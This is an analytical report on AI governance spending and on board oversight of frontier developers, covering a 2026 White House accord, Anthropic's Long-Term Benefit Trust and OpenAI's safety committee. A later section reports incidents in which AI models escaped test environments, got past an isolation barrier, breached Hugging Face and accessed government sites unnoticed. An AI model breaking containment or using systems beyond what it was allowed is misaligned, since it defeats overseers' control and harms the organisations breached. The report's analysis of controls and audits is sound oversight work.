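IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) gives comparable figures for cybersecurity from 587 security chiefs. Their companies spent an average of 10.9% of their IT budgets on security in 2025, or 0.69% of revenue. In 2020 the figures were 8.6% and 0.50%. IANS sells research to security chiefs, and its partner Artico Search recruits them, so both benefit when security budgets grow.

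Security's share of IT spending peaked at 11.9% in 2024. It then fell, even though the average security budget grew by 4%, because IT spending grew faster, partly because of AI. Spending on AI governance could also rise while its share falls.

Security budgets have grown more slowly than AI spending. The average security budget grew 5% in 2026. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 55% of the 500 American security executives in IANS's latest survey had flat or reduced budgets. In its May forecast, Gartner estimated that world AI spending would grow 47% over the same year.

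Financial controls cost far less than security. Based on the GAO and Protiviti figures given earlier, they cost a company with $1 billion in revenue a little over 0.1% of that revenue.

If companies did spend 8.6% of their AI budgets on governance in 2025, that matches the share of their IT budgets they spent on security in 2020. The two percentages have different bases, so the match does not mean that AI governance is only a few years behind security. With AI at 15% of the IT budget, 8.6% of AI spending is 1.3% of IT spending, about an eighth of what security receives.

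### One company's three bills

The machinery maker in the earlier example has revenue of $2 billion. Without a figure for IT spending at manufacturers, this estimate uses the one for retailers and hospitality companies, which spent 3.9% of revenue on IT in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026). At that rate, the machinery maker would have an IT budget of $78 million. If 15% of that went to AI, its AI budget would be about $12 million.

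| Bill | Low case | High case | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $8.5 million | $15 million | 0.43% to 0.75% |
| Controls over financial reporting | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | 0.06% to 0.08% |
| AI governance | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | 0.03% to 0.06% |

For cybersecurity, the low case is 10.9% of the IT budget. The high case is 0.75% of revenue, the figure for retail and hospitality in RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Both cases fit the IANS range cited in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026), from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those above $10 billion.

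The estimated cost of financial controls adds the increase in audit fees that GAO measured to Protiviti's range for internal costs. The low estimate includes only the fee increase in the year a company lost its exemption, while the high estimate also includes the increases in the years before and after. Neither includes the rest of the audit fee. The companies GAO studied were mostly smaller than this one, so this company's actual cost is probably higher.

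The low and high cases for AI governance are 5% and 10% of the AI budget. A quarter of the companies in IBM's data spent 5% or less, and some may have spent almost nothing. Another quarter spent 10% or more. The company therefore spends roughly 12 to 14 times as much on security as on AI governance.

If a governance specialist costs $200,000 a year including benefits, the low case pays for three people and no software, and the high case pays for six people. The 9.8 people that the average organization in the IAPP survey expected to need would cost nearly $2 million, or 16% of the AI budget.

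Governance spending also has to grow as fast as AI spending to keep its share. If AI takes 25% of the IT budget in 2027, as IBM's executives expect, the AI budget will rise to $19.5 million. If a company spent $1.2 million on governance and raised that by 5%, the average increase for security in 2026, governance would fall from 10% of AI spending to 6.5%.

### Where governance costs hide

Suppose the machinery maker pays $400,000 a year for the software behind its payment agent. The legal department spends $30,000 reviewing the contract, the security team spends $40,000 testing the agent with forged invoices, the accounts department spends $50,000 phoning suppliers who change their bank details, and internal audit spends $30,000 retesting the controls. Governance costs $150,000, or 27% of the $550,000 total. But the AI budget includes only the $400,000 for software, so an executive who looked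 there for governance spending would find none.

Companies' actual budgets also divide this spending among several categories. In *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, Hinton (2026) reports that only 24% of organizations in IANS's 2026 survey track AI separately within the security budget. Another 38% combine it with other security spending, and 38% pay for it from IT, data or innovation budgets. These figures include both tools that use AI to defend networks and protection for the company's own AI, so even the 24% may not know what they spend on governance. The separate AI category, which IANS added to its survey in 2026, accounts for 3% of security spending.

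Fuelle and Sentinella likewise found that half of AI governance professionals typically work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. More than half of respondents expected privacy, legal and compliance, security and IT departments to take on more AI governance work. If a privacy lawyer spends one day a week on AI, a fifth of that lawyer's salary is AI governance spending, but few companies record lawyers' time closely enough to measure it.

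Some costs are even harder to separate. An engineer who limits how much an AI agent can spend is both building the product and governing it. A company that builds controls into its systems from the start may therefore report less governance spending than one that adds a review at the end, even if its systems are safer.

### Whether companies spend too little

The ratio of governance spending to AI spending cannot show whether a company spends enough on governance, because the amount it needs depends on what its AI does. A bank that spends $1 million on a model that approves loans needs more testing than a retailer that spends $10 million on software that drafts product descriptions. The amount also depends on how much the AI is used. If the cost of running a model halves and a company uses it twice as much, its AI budget stays the same, but it has twice as many decisions to check.

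Matching security's share would not prove that spending was adequate either, because only 11% of the security chiefs in IANS's 2025 survey said they had enough staff to carry out their plans. A company that bases its budget on its competitors' budgets may repeat their mistakes.

In opinion surveys, most respondents indicate that their companies spend too little. Besides the IAPP's 64%, ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found that 58% of respondents thought their security budgets insufficient for AI-related risks, and 60% of the executives in IBM's ethics survey called lack of money a key obstacle. But ISG advises companies on technology, and most of these respondents would manage or sell whatever the extra money bought.

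Missing controls are better evidence because they don't depend on whether anyone feels underfunded. Well under half of the organizations in IBM's ethics survey had an inventory, and in its 2026 survey 70% said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track. *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight* (Geller, 2026) describes a report in which employees' unapproved use of AI remained a problem even as IT and security budgets grew.

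An inventory is also fairly cheap. In the machinery maker's low case, one of the three specialists could probably build and maintain it. Companies without one therefore probably have a problem with priorities as well as budgets. Good evidence supports the claim that many companies do too little to govern AI. It is also plausible that they spend too little on it, but that claim rests mainly on the views of interested parties, and few companies could produce the spending total needed to test it.

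### Whether governance spending reduces incidents or raises profits

IBM found that companies in the top quarter for AI ethics spending attributed 30% more operating profit to AI, averaged over two years, than those in the bottom quarter. The same executives estimated both the spending and the profit. Companies whose AI already makes money can afford more governance, and companies experienced with AI tend to be good at both profiting from it and governing it. IBM's researchers say that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefit and link it to how mature a company's AI is. The executives also reported a 20% improvement in preventing AI ethics incidents, but the share they credited to the spending was their own estimate.

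The 2026 survey compared ways of governing AI rather than amounts spent on it. IBM (2026) and Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 senior executives in 33 geographies. Companies that built controls into their AI systems had operating margins 18% higher than those relying on manual governance, and 25% fewer incidents, according to People Matters. They also ran 16 times as many agents. If both comparisons use total counts, their incidents per agent were about 95% lower. Controls alone are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The companies probably differ in other ways, such as using their agents for simpler tasks or defining incidents differently.

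The number of incidents in that survey is still a reason for boards to pay attention. Organizations reported an average of 54 incidents involving AI agents in a year, of which 17%, or about nine, were severe. Of the severe incidents, 37% exposed data or breached security, and 33% caused failures that spread from one system to others.

Gartner surveyed 360 organizations in 2025 and found that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. This is weak evidence that the software works, since a company that takes governance seriously enough to buy a platform probably does other things well too. Effective governance also doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

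EY found that reviews uncovered problems and changed deployment decisions. This finding is more useful because it describes what happened inside the companies. It suggests that testing catches faults before customers encounter them, though EY sells such reviews and did not measure how much harm they prevented.

Research on AI governance has no natural experiment like the $75 million threshold for section 404. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI may provide one once they apply, if researchers can compare systems that barely qualify as high-risk with systems that just miss qualifying. Companies may spoil the comparison by redesigning or relabeling systems to avoid the rules.

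### What boards see when they approve an AI budget

No known survey has asked whether the AI budgets boards receive include a line for governance. Most of these budgets probably don't, since few companies track even AI security spending separately. Fuelle and Sentinella found that 61% of respondents had trouble reporting on AI governance because they lacked tangible measures, while only 10% said the board did not support the work. Staff seem to be held back more by the difficulty of measuring governance than by directors' unwillingness to hear about it.

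Giving AI its own line in the security budget may help protect its funding. In IANS's 2026 survey, about 70% of organizations that tracked AI separately in the security budget reported more funding for it, compared with 42% of those that mixed it with other security spending and 31% of those that paid for it from other departments' budgets. As Hinton notes, the figures do not show whether the separate line or the increase came first. A company may also create a separate line because its AI spending has already grown large.

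Directors would learn more from the governance cost of each large AI project, including work that other departments pay for, than from a single company-wide total, which would be hard to calculate. The machinery maker's board could then see that the payment agent costs $550,000 a year, not $400,000, and that $50,000 of this pays for telephone checks on suppliers' bank details. A director could ask whether anyone had hired staff for those checks before the agent started work. In the earlier example, no staff were ready, and the fraud that followed cost $270,000, more than the checks would cost over five years.

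## The White House accord and the boards of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models available. Each company is supposed to have an independent board committee that oversees the controls on its models. No federal rule requires public companies in general to have such a committee for AI or cybersecurity.

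### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text fills one page and the signatures another. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), although the term often means AI that far exceeds human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

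Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the agreement's four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
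- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of these people, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

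Several of these companies had made a similar promise in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord's main addition is the board committee, and it does not specify who would fill those roles either.

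Executives signed the accord, but an executive cannot create a board committee alone. The board has to adopt a charter for the committee and appoint its members.

### How the four layers compare with a financial audit

Each layer has a counterpart in the system that Congress built for financial reporting.

| Layer of the accord | Counterpart in financial audit | What the counterpart adds |
|---|---|---|
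| Controls on models | Internal controls over financial reporting | Management assesses them every year and publishes any material weakness |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit | The team has no part in running what it tests, and answers to the board |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | The external auditor's opinion on controls | A registered firm follows a set standard and publishes its opinion |
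| An independent board committee | The audit committee | The law defines independence and lets the committee hire, pay and dismiss the auditor |

The board committee is the closest match. It would hear directly from the people who run the controls and those who test them, which would prevent a chief executive from being the only reader of the auditor's report, as Coster was at McKesson. Companies are to "partner with" an auditor, but the accord does not specify who chooses it. If managers pick the firm and set its fee, the firm has a reason to please them.

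The internal team is a looser match because it has to check the controls and also make sure that problems get fixed. The three lines model separates these jobs, because a team that redesigns a faulty control and later tests it is reviewing its own work.

The words "auditor or evaluator" also cover two kinds of work. An evaluator typically tests a model, for instance by measuring how well it can break into a computer network. An auditor examines whether the company's controls work, for instance by checking whether staff reviewed every alarm last month. A model can be dangerous or fairly harmless whether or not those controls work, so a board needs both kinds of report. Under this wording, a company could hire only an evaluator and still argue that it had complied.

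### What the accord leaves out

The accord contains no testing standard, so a pass has no agreed meaning. If an evaluator runs a model 3,000 times in a sealed test environment and it never escapes, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true escape rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the runs are independent and typical of real use. A developer that runs the model a million times a month could still have nearly 1,000 escapes a month. Evaluators might disagree about whether to approve the controls on that evidence. Accountants have an agreed test for such decisions, the definition of a material weakness.

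No one supervises AI evaluators the way the PCAOB supervises financial auditors. An evaluator that did careless work would damage its reputation only if someone found out.

Sarbanes-Oxley makes chief executives certify facts about the accounts and controls every quarter. The accord's signatories made promises about the future, which are much harder to prove false than a statement that the controls worked last quarter. An executive who had to certify that the committee knew of every serious containment failure would have a personal reason to ask staff for the full list.

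The accord also sets no deadlines for forming the committee, hiring the auditor or repairing a fault. This is a serious gap because the technology changes so quickly that a report on the model a company used in January may describe little of what it is running by June.

The company does not have to publish the auditor's findings or report incidents to the public, and faces no penalty for doing neither, whereas a stock exchange can delist a company that lacks a proper audit committee. The accord also has no equivalent of the confidential complaints channel, although staff who work on a model are often the first to see that a control has failed.

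The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. A listed company that told investors it had followed the accord when it hadn't could face a claim for misleading them, as SolarWinds did over its password policy. In Delaware, a shareholder could cite the accord as evidence that the company's own leaders considered a board committee necessary. But breaking a voluntary promise is not breaking a law, so the accord would not make the oversight of models a matter of legal compliance, on which judges are stricter.

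### Who could audit a frontier developer

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's main gap is that it does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might test controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Customers could then mistake a favorable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of the assessors' work. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but accountants needed similar rules after Enron.

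The work also needs two kinds of expertise that few firms combine. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while auditors know how to test controls and judge evidence. One attempt to combine them pairs an established examination of security controls by accountants with the AIUC-1 certificate, which involves retesting AI agents every quarter. The startup AIUC released the certificate's standard in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large companies, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The certificate concerns agents that businesses use, a narrower subject than a developer's controls during training.

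Independent audits of frontier developers had begun before the accord. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by AVERI, a nonprofit organization. AVERI took no payment for the audit and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. That removes the conflict of interest Andersen had as Enron's paid auditor, but someone else has to pay, and donations may not cover repeated audits of every large developer. The compromise in Sarbanes-Oxley does not depend on donations, because the company pays for the audit while its independent directors choose the auditor and set the fee.

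An auditor examining a frontier model may also need to see details that would help a competitor or a hacker. A European code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, objects that such rules demand security and privacy without explaining how to achieve them. Tryens favors a secure computing environment that lets auditors examine what they need without making the developer hand over everything.

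A developer can also grant outside evaluators access that is of little use. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight. An audit committee could examine the same question for any evaluator by finding out which tests the evaluator wanted to run but could not.

### A first step or self-regulation

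Zuckerberg told reporters the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" but "a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Amodei, who has called for slower development of frontier models, also described it as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

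One argument for starting with a voluntary accord is that the companies could sign it in one afternoon, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made the House's earlier AI principles obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Another argument is that a detailed law might lock in poor testing methods before anyone had developed good ones. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

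The administration also prefers this approach in principle. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump added the practical argument that models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That is a stronger reason to doubt a one-day inspection than to doubt the accord's third layer, in which an outsider examines the controls.

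Critics answer that the companies will be judging themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority will receive the reports or be able to impose sanctions. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

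Both sides can find support in the history of audit. In 1940 the SEC also left a profession in charge of its own standards, and advice about audit committees did spread and become a rule. But that took decades, and scandals sped it up more than goodwill did. When the New York Stock Exchange finally required audit committees, it could also delist companies that did not comply, a power nobody has over the accord's signatories.

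Some developers have proposed legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). A law would also bind competitors, which matters to a company that fears falling behind if it waits for an auditor and its rivals don't.

In October Trump announced another government body, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton chaired the SEC when it issued its 2018 cybersecurity guidance, so he knows the audit system well. Senior officials can put pressure on companies, but the PCAOB's influence over auditors comes from its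 legal power to inspect and punish them.

### What the 2026 incidents would have tested

The accord's wording about hacking reflects a series of incidents in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments. One OpenAI model got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC. According to Görgen, the company did not notice this at first.

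These incidents happened at companies that already had the first layer, controls, but the controls failed in different ways. In the Anthropic cases, the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models then discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Both the barrier and the models' judgment, which should have been a second safeguard, failed. In the Hugging Face case, the barrier was in place, but the model got past it. On the government websites, monitoring also failed.

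The second layer could have caught the misconfiguration with a simple check. Before each test, someone outside the team running it can try to open an external website from inside the environment. If the page loads, the test doesn't start. Reading the policy on sealed environments would not have revealed the problem, just as hearing that Equifax had a strict policy on security fixes would not have shown a director whether the fixes were installed.

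Whether an outside auditor would have helped depends on the scope of its work. An evaluator hired to measure a model's hacking skill could have done that job well without asking whether the developer's test environments were sealed. Evaluators run dangerous tests too, so the arrangement also has to cover their equipment. To test the company's monitoring, an auditor could stage a harmless breach without warning and measure how long the company takes to notice.

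According to a New York Times report that Basu describes, OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the Hugging Face breach. The board committee would have needed to act then, but if it had received reports only through those executives, it might never have heard of the warnings. It would have needed private meetings with the checking team or a channel that any employee could use. It would also have needed the authority to stop tests until someone had answered the concerns, since a report after the breach would have come too late to prevent it.

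The courts may impose some accountability in the meantime. Plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach argue that the model's autonomy is no defense.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has an unusual check on its board that predates the accord. In 2023 it created Class T shares, which only its Long-Term Benefit Trust can hold. The Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company, so they can weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'.

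The Class T shares let the Trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, until it could elect a majority. Ordinary shareholders were to elect the others.

Under the 2023 design of Anthropic's Trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes in it.

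The strength of that protection depends on who owns the votes and how the company counts them. If an override needs 80% of all votes and holders of 85% take part, about 94% of the votes cast must favor it, which is very hard to achieve among thousands of public investors. But if a small group of founders and early investors together held 80% of the votes, they could overrule the Trust in a single meeting. Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did on November 19, 2026, makes the first situation more likely, unless the public's shares carry fewer votes.

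Critics argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had not disclosed how large a supermajority was needed to override it. Some also asked whether a shareholder agreement could dictate how the Trust votes its Class T shares. These objections would matter most in a conflict over profit, when investors have the most reason to override the Trust.

Even a secure Trust would have limited power. It can choose directors who take safety seriously and remove those who don't, but it does not approve models or direct the staff. If trustees learned that a dangerous model was due for release within days, they could press the directors to stop the release or try to replace those directors. Like directors, trustees also depend largely on the company to tell them about such dangers.

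The stock market listing gives Anthropic's directors duties that the Trust did not. The company must now have an audit committee, although under the rules for newly listed companies only one member must be independent at first, a majority within 90 days and all within a year. Management must assess financial controls every year, starting with the second annual report. Directors can also be personally liable for material falsehoods in the registration statement, the filing required for a public offering, unless they show they took reasonable care.

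These rules protect investors from false statements and bad accounts. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Basu, and that errors by autonomous models could have real-world consequences. Disclosing those risks better protects the company against a claim that it hid them. But the law will require an outside opinion on the controls over Anthropic's revenue, not on the controls that keep its models inside a test environment.

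The Trust and the accord's board committee could strengthen each other. The Trust would influence who sits on the committee, and the committee would get the regular reports and private meetings that trustees lack.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, a board committee has direct power over releases. The company formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. That September, Altman left and the committee became independent, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter. The committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns.

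The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general set conditions for not opposing the change. A nonprofit foundation controls the business, and the committee is part of the foundation's board. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. Its chair may attend the business's board meetings but may not join that board.

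| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Outside the board | Part of the foundation's board |
| Main power | Electing and removing some directors | Requiring safeguards and halting releases |
| Power over a single model | Only through directors | Direct |
| Main weakness | Shareholders may be able to override it | It depends on hearing about problems in time |

OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the accord's fourth layer. Its power over releases goes further in one respect than the powers of an audit committee, which can refuse to recommend the accounts but cannot stop the company from selling its products. The 2026 incidents show why this power is not enough, because models broke into outside systems during testing, before there was any release to approve. The accord's first layer covers training as well as deployment, so a committee that followed the accord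 would need reports from the start of development and a say over risky tests.

OpenAI's history also raises doubts about how much a board's formal power matters in a crisis. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

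Whichever account is right, the directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Halting one model is a smaller step, and a committee may find it easier to defend if it can cite a written test result. Anthropic's trustees could meet the same resistance if they replaced directors against the wishes of staff and investors.

OpenAI is not yet subject to the rules for listed companies. On the day of the accord, Altman said the company would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

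### How outsiders could tell whether the signatories follow through

The six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices when they signed it, according to Deutscher. For some, the fourth layer may require only a change to an existing committee's charter. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have long had independent audit committees because they are listed. Meta's audit and privacy committee was already overseeing at least part of its AI. Only months before, Alphabet's shareholders had voted down a proposal to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. For any committee at xAI, the main concern is whether its members are independent of Musk.

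Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia usually publish their proxy statements in the spring, so their 2027 statements should give the first full account of their boards since the accord. A sentence declaring support for the accord would tell investors much less than the name of the responsible committee, the date it hired the outside auditor, what the auditor examined and whether the committee met the auditor without managers present. A company without listed shares has no proxy statement to file with the SEC, and would have to volunteer these facts or give them to a regulator.

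AI developers are making new promises before the results of their earlier ones are known. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among the developers that agreed to the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland two months earlier and call for a "human-centred approach" to AI. A board committee could usefully keep one list of the company's promises under such agreements, with a named manager and a date for each.
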